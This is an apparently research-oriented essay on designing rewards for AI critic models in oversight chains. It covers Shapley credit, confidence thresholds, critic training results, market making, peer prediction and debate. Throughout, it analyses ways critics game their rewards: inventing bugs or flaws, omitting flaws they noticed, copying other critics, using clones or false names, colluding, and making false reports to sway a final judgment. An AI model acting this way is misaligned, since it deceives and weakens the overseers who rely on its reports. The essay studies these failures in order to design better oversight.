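An exact Shapley value needs a result for each of the 2^n subsets of n critics, which means 8 results for three critics, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. A program can instead sample M random orders and record every critic's contribution in each, which takes about M × n runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few hundred orders are enough for a stable ranking. For ten critics, though, 200 orders would take 2,000 runs, nearly twice as many as the exact calculation needs, unless the program reuses results. Sampling helps with longer chains, since the same 200 orders for twenty critics take 4,000 runs instead of more than a million.

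| Method | What it does to a turn | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Delta scoring | nothing | none |
| Leave-one-out with re-runs | removes one critic | n |
| Yang and colleagues | removes every subset of agents | up to 2^n, or about M × n |
| C3 | has the same agent write it again | 16 per turn in its main reliability test |
| PROVER | restarts before and after a segment | 16 per chosen segment |
| SAVOIR | removes sets of utterances | up to 400 per dialogue |

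A re-run only has to start at the first changed turn, so testing a change near the end of a chain takes little computation. Deleting text takes even less, because the judge only has to read shortened transcripts. PROVER examines only one segment from some groups of runs, so it generated just 2.4% to 16.8% more text than ordinary training. SHARP's training time per batch roughly doubled, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, when it credited every worker.

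Longer chains stretch a fixed budget. Suppose a program spends B runs on one turn, divided equally among n alternatives. For C3, the variance that randomness in the continuations adds to an alternative's credit is

σ² n² / (B(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the final result after one alternative. For 16 runs and four alternatives, this comes to σ²/3. The number of agents isn't in the formula, but the budget has to cover all of their turns. Eight runs spread over five turns leave fewer than two alternatives per turn, so there is nothing to compare.

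### Do Shapley shares rule out free-riding?

Yang and colleagues say that Shapley shares distribute reward fairly, "with no credit inflation or free-riding", because duplicating another agent's work adds almost nothing. Their paper is theoretical, with no experiments, so the patch example is a fair test. The claim is false with deleted text, since B collects 29% of the reward for repeating A.

Yang and colleagues, however, replay the original run up to a removed agent's first turn rather than deleting text. The remaining agents then write their turns again. Under this method, a critic that adds nothing of its own gets zero credit, as they claim.

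Re-running causes a problem if B can find the fault but doesn't look for it when A has already spoken. Once the program removes A, B finds the fault and moves the judgment to 0.8. B's share is again 0.184, all of it from runs without A. Training then attaches that reward to B's turn in the real chain, which only agreed with A, so re-running rewards B for work it could have done but didn't. This case is probably common, because developers often build chains from copies of one model.

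With deleted text, B's incentives are easy to work out. Suppose A has reported a check that is right 80% of the time, and C will later report an independent one. These are B's average rewards over faulty and sound patches, before any cost of checking:

| B's turn | Delta scoring | Shapley, text deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Restates A | 0 | 0.085 |
| Checks and reports only its own finding | 0.126 | 0.137 |
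| Checks, reports its finding and restates A | 0.126 | 0.195 |

Restating A carries some risk, since B's share would have been −0.509 if the patch had been sound and the findings wrong. But on average it increases a critic's reward, even if the critic has done its own check, so training would favour turns that repeat everything said before them. Shapley shares also reward checking less. For a critic that restates A anyway, checking adds 0.109, compared with 0.126 under delta scoring. If 0.12 were deducted from the reward for each check, B would check under delta scoring but only restate A under Shapley shares.

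Yang and colleagues have a second step that is meant to discourage padding. It divides an agent's share φ among its k messages, so that a message gets

φ × [1/k + λ(s − s̄)],

where s is a judge's label of −1, 0 or 1, s̄ is the agent's average label, and λ is at most ½. Suppose a critic with a positive share writes one useful message, labelled 1, and one redundant message, labelled 0. Even at the strongest setting, the redundant message gets a quarter of the share. It earns less than the useful message, but training still has some reason to produce it.

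### Clones and false names

Copying can also benefit the critic that made the original finding, because each extra identity gives it another chance to join first. If A and C are the only critics, each gets a share of 0.316. If A enters a second time under another name and repeats itself, its two identities together get 0.368 under text deletion, and C's share drops to 0.265. With ten identities, A would get 0.442. As A adds more identities, its total approaches 0.470, the share it would get if it always joined first.

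Han and colleagues prove a general version of this. When contributions have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original, replication never lowers a player's total Shapley payment. They had markets for training data in mind, where a seller could submit the same data under several names. When the same weights are used for both A and B in a chain, training on the rewards for both turns favours repetition in the same way, even without fraud.

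When findings are complements, a critic can raise its credit by splitting its finding between several names, but not by copying it. In the timeout example with even odds, each of the two critics gets 0.347. If A copies its half under a second name, its total falls to 0.231, because B is now the only critic nobody can replace. Suppose A instead splits its half between two names, one reporting which setting supplies the timeout and the other reporting that setting's unit. If all three facts are necessary, each of the three names gets a third of 0.693, and A's total rises to 0.462. Using several identities in this way is called a *false-name attack*.

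Han and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the *Banzhaf value*, which gives equal weight to every subset of the other critics:

(1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

It drops the requirement that the shares add up to the group's result. In exchange, merging two players into one leaves their combined payment unchanged, so A gains nothing from one clone or one split. In the patch example, each of A's two copies gets 0.158, which keeps the total at 0.316, and a third copy would lower the total to 0.237. But the payment to C, the honest critic, still falls from 0.316 to 0.239 when A adds the first clone, so a rival could clone itself just to hurt C.

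If a developer knows which identities belong together, it can average only over the orders that keep them next to each other, a variant called the *Owen value*. A and its clone then share 0.316, and C keeps its own 0.316. This works well for two entries from the same vendor, but not against a vendor that hides the connection. Re-running the chain doesn't help either, because a clone that shares A's abilities can find the fault when A is absent. The two copies then receive 0.368, as they did with deleted text.

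### Shares that respect the order

The Shapley formula doesn't account for B speaking after A. A developer could average only over the orders in which B joins after A (A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B). With deleted text, B's share then falls to zero without any re-runs. A gets 0.368 and C gets 0.265, so B's reward has gone to A, the critic it copied. A still gains from having a clone, because requiring B to join later makes A more likely to join early.

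*Asymmetric Shapley values* lets the developer weight orders differently. The resulting values keep efficiency, the null-player rule and linearity, but not symmetry. If the orders A, B, C and C, A, B each have a weight of one half, A and C get 0.316 each and B gets nothing. But choosing these weights requires knowing that B copied A, which the transcript doesn't show. With these weights, B would get nothing even if it had found the fault independently.

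The extreme choice is to give all the weight to the order in which the critics actually spoke. The critic at turn t then gets

v(first t critics) − v(first t − 1 critics).

Removing critics from the end of a chain doesn't change the earlier turns, because the earlier critics never read the later ones. The result for the first t critics is therefore the score of p_t, and each critic's share is the delta payment. Computing this share needs no extra runs, and clones that only repeat A earn nothing, but Alice again has a reason to wait for Bob.

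Another version of the delta payment keeps later critics in the chain and re-runs them from just before and just after a critic's turn. That critic earns the change in the *expected final score*. PROVER's credit has this form for a single agent. In the timeout example with even odds, this version rewards a clue that leaves the current judgment at 0.5. But if C is certain to complete the work, A gets the whole 0.693 and C gets nothing, because the expected score after A's turn already includes C's contribution.

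A developer can also get Shapley shares on average without running any subsets, by giving each critic one turn, shuffling the order for every patch and using ordinary delta scoring. On patches like the example, A would earn 0.470 when it came before C and 0.163 when it came after, averaging 0.316, and B would earn zero in every position if it had nothing of its own to add. Critics couldn't choose to wait, because the program would set the order. But the critic with the milliseconds clue would still have no reason to write it down when it went first, and if it left the clue out, the average would no longer be the Shapley share.

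## How sure should a critic be before it objects?

Even a critic with a single turn and no reason to wait for others has to decide whether a suspicion is worth raising. If it reports a probability and is rewarded by a proper scoring rule, it can report a 20% suspicion as 0.2. In a written list of faults, however, each fault is either included or left out. The reward for the list then sets a threshold, the confidence above which adding a fault raises the expected reward. Critics learn to keep quiet about faults they have half noticed if the threshold is high, and to report faults that probably don't exist if it is low, even without any strategy towards other critics.

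### Thresholds for three rewards

He and colleagues derive the threshold for three ways of scoring a group's list. Suppose the group has reported r different faults, h of them real, and the material contains t real faults in total. One critic has another candidate fault, which is real with probability q.

*Recall* is h/t, where t is the number of real faults and h is the number the group has found. Reporting another real fault raises recall by 1/t, and reporting a false one doesn't change it. If an objection has probability q of being right, reporting it therefore raises expected recall by q/t. This gain is positive whenever q is above zero, so a critic rewarded for recall does best by reporting every possible fault it can think of.

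*Precision* is the share of the reported faults that are real, h/r. The *F1 score* combines it with recall and equals 2h/(r + t). Reporting the candidate adds 1 to r whether or not the fault is real, and adds 1 to h with probability q, so the expected score becomes

2(h + q)/(r + t + 1).

Reporting a candidate that has probability q of being real raises the expected F1 above its current value, 2h/(r + t), when (h + q)(r + t) > h(r + t + 1). This simplifies to q > h/(r + t), which is half the current F1. If the group has reported four faults (r = 4), two of them real (h = 2), and there are five real faults in total (t = 5), its F1 is 4/9. The critic should then report any candidate with more than a 2/9 chance of being real, about 22%.

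F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold never exceeds one half. The threshold falls with F1, so the critics that are worst at recognising real faults have the most reason to guess. For example, a group with an F1 of 0.1 gains by reporting a fault it considers only 6% likely to be real.

The third reward adds 1/t for a real fault and subtracts c/t for a false one. The expected gain is

[q − c(1 − q)]/t,

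which is positive when q > c/(1 + c). If a false fault costs half of what a real one earns, c is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third. A developer who wants critics to be 90% sure can solve the same formula for c, which gives 9. In training, q is how often claims of that kind turn out to be real, whatever confidence the model expresses.

Shapley shares can raise the threshold further, because critics that report the same fault split the reward or penalty equally. Suppose two other critics will also report the fault if it is real, but no other critic will report it if it isn't. The critic then earns a third of the reward if it is right and takes the whole penalty if it is wrong. With c = 0.5, it needs to be 60% sure instead of 33%. This does little harm as long as the other two do report the fault.

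### From thresholds to training

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in groups of four to find contradictions planted in software documentation. A claim consisted of two passages that supposedly contradicted each other. The table compares claims early and late in training.

| Reward | Threshold | Late steps | Claims per run | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, each agent scored alone | 0 | 27–31 | 0.8 → 36.0 | 0.34 → 0.05 |
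| Recall, Shapley shares | 0 | 8–10 | 3.0 → 4.1 | 0.30 → 0.24 |
| F1, Shapley shares | F1/2 | 6–10 | 3.6 → 4.8 | 0.25 → 0.20 |
| False claims cost half, Shapley shares | 1/3 | 10–12 | 3.1 → 0.8–1.8 | 0.28 → 0.42–0.54 |

In the first run, real findings rose from roughly 0.3 to 1.8, while false ones rose from about 0.5 to 34. Recall doesn't count false findings, so training looked very successful by that measure.

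The penalty had the opposite effect. Precision rose and the number of claims fell, but the critics also dropped correct findings. He and colleagues explain that a group of models this small rarely reaches one-third confidence in any claim. The early figures fit this explanation. When 28% of claims are right, the average claim gains 0.28 in reward and loses 0.36 in penalties, so a group that can't separate its good claims from its bad ones scores best by making none. A stronger model might do well under the same penalty. For a weak one, a developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as precision improves, though the experiment didn't try this.

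The runs differed in more than their rewards. They lasted for different numbers of steps, started from different numbers of claims and didn't all divide credit the same way. These results also come from training, whereas the paper compared credit rules on unseen documents. The figures fit the predicted directions, but they don't show how much of the jump to 36 claims came from recall and how much from scoring each agent alone.

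### What does a false alarm cost?

The right threshold depends on what happens after an objection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI trained its code reviewer. They want comments for which

q × S − V − (1 − q) × F

is as high as possible, where S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. Raising the comment is worthwhile when

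q > (V + F)/(S + F).

If checking takes no effort, this is He and colleagues' threshold with c = F/S. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes an engineer 10 minutes and that the patience lost to a false alarm is as bad as losing another 5. A bug that would waste ten hours is then worth mentioning at 2.5% confidence, and one that would waste an hour at 23%. A confusing variable name that would waste 12 minutes requires 88% confidence. A typo that would waste 5 minutes isn't worth mentioning even when the reviewer is certain. A single penalty for every false claim can't produce all of these thresholds, so the reward has to take severity into account.

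OpenAI chose high precision for the code reviewer that engineers see and accepted somewhat lower recall, because people stop using a noisy tool. Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That figure isn't quite its precision, since an engineer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. For automatic checks that only supply rewards while a coding model trains, Trębacz and colleagues instead recommend catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerating false alarms.

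The same reasoning applies within an oversight chain. If another model will check each finding, using the equivalent of one minute of an engineer's time, and will filter out false alarms, an early critic should report the one-hour bug whenever its confidence exceeds 1.7%. The last critic before a busy human should be much more selective. Giving every critic the same penalty would make the early ones report too little or the last one report too much.

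Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

### Known flaws that go unstated

Researchers noticed silence and invention in critics well before they had worked out these thresholds. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a model that can tell that an answer is poor can also say why. They had models choose between two answers in two ways. In one, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. (On the synthetic tasks, a program replaced the person.)

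The models did better at scoring than at critiquing on summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, which suggested that their critiques left out some problems they could detect. They did better at critiquing on arithmetic and reading comprehension. The gap on summaries stayed about the same as models grew. Saunders and colleagues offered a less troubling explanation for part of it, that a model might recognise a careless writer's style without having found a particular flaw. They had trained the models only on examples, not by reinforcement learning, so the gap wasn't caused by a reward for withholding criticism.

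Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes shows that they noticed a flaw but didn't report it. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested five of these models on flawed inputs. Their final responses omitted 46% of the flaws they had identified while reasoning. The models differed little in how often they identified a flaw while reasoning, and much more in how often they mentioned it in the response.

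*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on recommendation requests with a faulty premise, such as a request for a large-print book when the available data didn't include print size. On average, final responses pointed out the faulty premise 51.5% of the time. When they did, they usually explained the flaw correctly, so the main difficulty was raising it at all.

Models can also correct a mistake without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, and the models sometimes reached the right answer without saying they had found an error. A user might not mind, but a later critic in a chain would have no objection to examine.

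Both benchmarks test whether models raise flaws that nobody asked them to look for. A critic told to find faults would probably state more of them, so 46% isn't a good estimate of what an oversight chain loses. The figure does show that a model's silence is weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

### Invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran into the opposite problem with CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and then rank several critiques of it. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and trained the critic to score well with that reward model. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also made many more trivial complaints and reported many more bugs that didn't exist, though training had reduced both compared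 with ordinary ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

McAleese and colleagues adjusted this balance after training. A search program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

λ is a bonus for each comment. An extra comment helps a critique get chosen if it lowers the predicted rating by less than λ, so raising λ lowers the threshold for objecting. The researchers could choose any point on the trade-off by adjusting λ, but they didn't know which would be best for training other models. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than the search alone, catching about as many bugs as the critic and leaving in fewer false ones.

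Even a critique that is usually wrong can be useful. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who reviewed it substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without a critique, second raters gave such examples a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

Most of CriticGPT's training code had inserted bugs, and a critic trained this way may object too often when it later reviews mostly sound work. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of faulty patches and 20% of sound ones. If half the training patches are faulty, a critic that sees the sign should be 80% confident that the patch is faulty, and objecting is the better choice under every reward in the first table. If only 1% of real patches are faulty, it should be only 3.9% confident. A critic that had learned to object whenever it saw the sign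 would then raise about 25 false alarms for each real fault it caught. McAleese and colleagues tried training only on unmodified code, but the critics performed much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

### Three ways to reward one critique

The thresholds so far assume that somebody can tell whether each reported fault is real. Training programs often use something easier to measure. They may reward a critic when its overall verdict on an answer is right, when the author's revision succeeds, or when an outside check confirms the specific fault. In their simplest forms, these rewards treat the same critique quite differently:

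| What the critic does | Right verdict | Successful revision | Confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a real fault, which the author repairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names a real fault that the author can't repair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Names a real fault that the check can't test | 1 | 1 if repaired | 0 |
| Calls a faulty answer faulty but invents the reason | 1 | usually 0 | 0 |
| Rightly finds nothing wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |

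Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found the weakness of verdict rewards when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the model's grade and an expert's. When a proof was flawed, the grader could get the full reward by giving the right grade and inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade, and multiplied the two rewards together, so that inventing a flaw could reduce the reward for a correct grade to zero. By the checking model's own scores, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades, but training had rewarded the grader for scoring well with that model.

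Revision rewards have a different weakness. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, had one model solve mathematics problems, trained a second to criticise the solutions, and let the first revise. They tried three rewards based on the revision:

- 1 if the revised answer was right, and 0 otherwise.
- The correctness of the revised answer minus that of the original.
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

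The first two rewards both made the critic too cautious. It rarely changed right answers to wrong ones, but it didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. The two behaved alike, as expected, since the second is just the delta-scoring version of the first. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so it corrected more wrong answers but put more right ones at risk.

A threshold helps to explain the difference. Let f be the chance that an objection leads the author to repair a wrong answer, and b the chance that it leads the author to spoil a right one. Under the first two rewards, objecting to an answer that is wrong with probability q pays when

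q > b/(f + b).

Under the third, the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2, so b becomes 0.2b. If f and b are equal, the threshold falls from 50% to 17%. In both cases the threshold depends on how well the author revises. If the author can't repair a fault, f is zero and the critic gains nothing by reporting it, even though it may be the fault a judge most needs to know about.

This doesn't fully explain the caution, because b/(f + b) is the best threshold for getting correct final answers. Xi and colleagues found that the critics hadn't learned to judge well. Under each reward, the critics got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. The first rewarded only correct verdicts. The second rewarded successful revisions, kept a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalised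 the critic for drifting too far from its first-stage version.

With Qwen2.5-3B, a small and now old model, on a standard set of competition problems, the results were:

| Training | Right after revision | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | n/a |
| CTRL, an earlier method based on revisions | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
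| Both stages, second without the terms that protect judgment | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The second stage alone combines the two rewards and achieves most of the gain. Adding the first stage raises accuracy by one more percentage point. Verdicts improve over CTRL much more than final answers do, which matters if a judge will rely directly on the critic's verdict.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded critics only for faults that a separate validator confirmed. A writer model produced a short biography or a program, and the critic named one likely fault, such as a false date or a test the program would fail. The validator checked only that point. If the fault was real, the critic earned 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise, the rewards were reversed.

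RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks, about 439,000 compared with 77,000. In programming, RLAC averaged 53.2 across several benchmarks, while a method that ran a fixed set of tests averaged 52.3 from the same base model. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests during training, and the fixed-test method ran 7.86 million.

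An RLAC critic gets no reward for staying silent, so its confidence threshold for objecting is zero and it always objects. In the programming experiment, only about 40% of its proposed tests exposed a real error. The false alarms did little harm because the validator caught them before anyone acted on them. But the critic gets a reward of 1 for any confirmed fault, however serious, so its expected reward is higher for naming a date it is 90% sure is wrong than a security hole it is 30% sure exists. Scaling the reward by severity would correct this if there were a way to measure severity.

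The critic also had to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the writer learned to avoid the faults the critic usually looked for. When a smaller model wrote biographies, a frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than a trained one (82.5% against 81.7%). This was partly because the writer said less, giving 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. A penalty for errors can therefore make the writer, as well as the critic, say too little.

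When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's answers with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. A confirmed-fault reward is only as good as the check behind it, and many objections have no obvious check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes that critics supply one. Each objection must include a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a failing test, and counts as valid only if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget. A critic can also object that an answer skips too many steps for anyone to check it within the budget. This lets a critic with a vague suspicion report something specific, and makes the author responsible for explaining the answer.

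## What can critics be paid for when nobody knows the right answer?

If a developer rejects a patch, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. No test can settle whether a design is too complicated or a research plan is worth funding. Accuracy-based credit, delta scoring and Shapley shares of a score all need an outcome e, so a developer without one has to score critics using something else, such as the judge's final belief, a later report in the same chain, other critics' answers, or a win over an opponent. Each of these can favor a false answer, and critics will then follow the reward rather than the truth.

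### The judge's final belief

Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* bases its rewards on what the judge ends up believing. For a yes/no question, it trains a predictor and an adversary like this:

1. The predictor reads the question and any arguments so far, and predicts the probability that the judge will give at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
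3. The program adds the argument to the transcript and repeats both steps until the predictions settle or the turns run out.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a probability.

The predictor's loss at each step grows with the gap between its prediction and the judge's final probability. The adversary's loss shrinks as the prediction moves further in the next step. If the adversary's reward is the distance moved, a finding that moves the prediction on the patch from 0.5 to 0.8 gets a reward of 0.3. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. A good predictor would anticipate both findings in the patch example and give 0.941 before reading any argument.

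The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event it bets on. Such a trader profits most by pushing the event's probability as far as possible from the market price. If the price still doesn't move, it must already reflect everything such traders could do. Hubinger replaces the event with the judge's belief and the trader's influence with arguments, so once the prediction stops changing, it estimates what the judge would think after hearing every argument.

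But a judge can settle on a false belief. If the judge counts B's restatement as new evidence, the final probability is 0.985 instead of 0.941. The adversary then earns 0.043 for the restatement, and the predictor has to predict 0.985 to avoid a loss. Hubinger answers that the adversary can earn the same amount on its next turn by exposing the mistake. To make lies easier to expose, he would let the adversary question and inspect a saved copy of itself from the turn when it made the earlier argument. He accepts that the scheme can still fail if false arguments convince the judge more than true ones do.

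Rewarding movement can also reward silence. In the discussion of Hubinger's proposal, a commenter imagined a judge who has to estimate how many coins landed heads, while both models can see every coin. The problem appears even with one coin and one turn. Suppose the coin landed heads, and the judge will say 0.5 unless the adversary reveals it. If the predictor says 1 at the start, the adversary earns nothing by revealing the coin, but earns 0.5 by staying silent, because the judge then says 0.5. The two models reach an equilibrium only when the adversary reveals the coin half the time and the predictor says 0.75, even though both know the coin landed heads.

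In response to the commenter's version, Hubinger said that an adversary isn't myopic in the sense he requires if it considers how its habits affect earlier predictions. But in the one-coin version, silence earns the adversary more even if it considers only the present prediction.

A judge with limited abilities may also have to do more work under market making than in a debate. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and has to add up 1,000 numbers. In a debate, the two sides can narrow their disagreement to half of the list, then to a quarter, and after about ten steps reach a sum the judge can check. Under market making, the judge has to do roughly 1,000 additions, because it has no reason to trust a claim about half the list. Hubinger suggested letting the adversary quote the predictor's answers to smaller sums. The commenter pointed out that outside arithmetic this could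 become circular, with two wrong answers each used as evidence for the other.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried the procedure without training any models. They used the same model for both roles and instructed the adversary to move the prediction instead of rewarding it for doing so. The predictor made at most ten judgments per question and stopped early if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. The table shows the change in accuracy from its first judgment to its last, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each family.

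| Test | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 2.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| General common sense | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Basic moral judgments | 1.8 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Fairness | −1.0 | 10.0 | −0.9 |

The averages obscure differences between models and tests. Accuracy fell in 2 of the 35 combinations of a Qwen model and a test, and in 20 of the 45 combinations for the other two families. Llama's gain on misconceptions comes mostly from one model that improved by 17 points. Some of the gains may also come from simply answering again, since the baseline is the model's first answer. The stopping rule also counts judgments of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 as settled, although they fall on both sides of the question.

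### A later and better-informed report

The last critic in a chain has read everything that came before, so its judgment should usually be the best one available. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use that judgment in place of the truth. Each critic takes one turn, and after every turn the program ends the chain with a fixed probability α. If the last judgment is r, a critic that moved the judgment from p_{t−1} to p_t earns

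r ln(p_t / p_{t−1}) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p_t) / (1 − p_{t−1})).

This is the delta reward averaged over both outcomes, with r as the probability of a fault. If r is 0.941 in the patch example, A earns 0.388 for its finding and B earns nothing for restating it. The last k critics receive a flat fee instead, because they are too close to the final report to be scored against it safely.

A critic can expect later critics to agree with it on average, provided it reports honestly and they believe it. After its finding, A believes that the patch is faulty with probability 0.8. It should therefore expect C's finding to support a fault 68% of the time, raising the judgment to 0.941, and to contradict it 32% of the time, lowering the judgment to 0.5. The weighted average is 0.8, the same probability A reported.

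However, A's report also influences the final one. Suppose earlier critics have left the judgment at 0.8, and A has a new finding, right 80% of the time, that confirms the fault. An honest report moves the judgment to 0.941 and earns A 0.081 on average. A could instead pretend that its finding contradicted the fault and report 0.5. If only one more critic follows, with a weak finding that is right 60% of the time, the chain will end at 0.4 or 0.6, and the false report will earn A 0.199 on average.

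Evidence from more later critics removes the temptation, because it pulls the final judgment back towards the truth. In this example, A earns more by being honest once eight critics with weak findings follow. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a general bound on how many later critics are enough to make honest reporting an equilibrium. Their formula gives six if every finding is right 80% of the time. If A's finding is right 80% of the time and the later ones only 60%, it gives 59, because it covers every possible starting judgment.

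Random stopping prevents critics from predicting whether they will be among the last k. A critic that could tell it was among them would have no reason to check, because it would receive the flat fee whatever it did. Even with random stopping, the flat fees weaken every critic's incentive. With k = 6 and α = 0.1, a chain has ten critics on average, and each has a 47% chance of receiving the flat fee, which cuts the expected reward for a useful check nearly in half.

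The proof also requires that critics reason correctly from the same starting beliefs, that their findings be independent given the truth, and that every finding carry a minimum amount of information. Critics that restate instead of checking break the last condition. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the case where checking takes effort to future work.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet when the critics are copies of one model. If every critic, including the last, misses the same bug, the rule rewards a critic for agreeing with the mistake. A developer could avoid some of this by giving the last k turns to reviewers it already trusts. That also makes random stopping unnecessary, but it uses trusted reviewers on every patch. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown how language models would behave under the rule.

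### Agreement among peers

Another option is to ask critics separately and compare their answers. The simplest version rewards two critics for giving the same answer, which works badly. Suppose 1% of patches are faulty and each critic's check is right 80% of the time. Two critics who report what their checks indicate agree on 68% of patches. If both say "sound" every time without looking, they always agree. Economists call this an *uninformative equilibrium* because neither critic can gain by changing its own answer, but the answers contain no information about the patch.

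*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards a critic for making a peer's answer easier to predict. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a version in which a separate language model, the *expert*, estimates the probability of the peer's answer twice, once with and once without seeing the critic's answer. The critic earns

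ln Pr(peer's answer | critic's answer) − ln Pr(peer's answer).

If everyone always says "sound", the expert can predict the peer's answer without help, so the critic earns nothing. Honest checking earns more than that, because two checks of the same patch tend to agree. Here are the rewards when half of the patches are faulty and the expert knows how the critics behave:

| What two critics do | How often they agree | Average reward for each |
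|---|---|---|
| Both check independently | 68% | 0.066 |
| Both always say "sound" | 100% | 0 |
| One checks and the other copies it | 100% | 0.693 |

Copying earns ten times as much as checking, so this rule would fail badly if B could read A's verdict before giving its own. A developer could use it only on sealed first verdicts. Even then, two copies of a model that make the same mistakes would earn 0.693 each, although their two checks are no more useful to the judge than one. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out collusion, because their equilibrium proof covers only what critics privately know about the question.

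Their experiments worked better than that example might suggest. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, now an old model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the training never used the correct answers. Directly asking a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers recovered less.

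Weak experts often worked better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert who can't solve a problem must rely on the critic's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more and gets a lower score. In one comparison, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with the answers' correctness. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the correlation was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score lower. A 7-billion-parameter model that graded the answers directly reached 0.24. A developer therefore can't improve the method just by using a stronger expert, and needs some questions with known answers to choose a good one.

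How well scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Average scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 across areas of mathematics but −0.56 across areas of general knowledge, perhaps because many models share the same false beliefs about general knowledge. When two or three of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive answers higher than the honest ones. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest answers higher when two of the four were deceptive, but gave mixed results with three.

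### Winning against an opponent

Debate bases rewards on a contest instead of agreement. One model proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version tested at Google DeepMind in which the judge votes eight times. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The game is *constant-sum* because the two rewards always add up to 1, and its incentives are the same as in a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

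Under this credit rule, a critic gives up votes to its opponent if it withholds a convincing objection in its only turn, or if it admits that a correct answer is correct. A false objection that wins one of the eight votes earns 0.125, while an honest concession that leaves all eight with the proposer earns nothing. How confident a critic must be before objecting therefore depends on what the judge will believe, and a critic can gain reward from an objection it knows is wrong.

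Free-riding becomes harder because the critic has no teammate whose work it can repeat. But it can still collect an unearned reward. If the judge would reject an answer six times out of eight without any criticism, a silent critic earns 0.75. Subtracting this baseline reveals the unearned part and, as with delta scoring, doesn't change the critic's incentives. Several critics on the same side would also have to divide their reward, which brings back the original problem.

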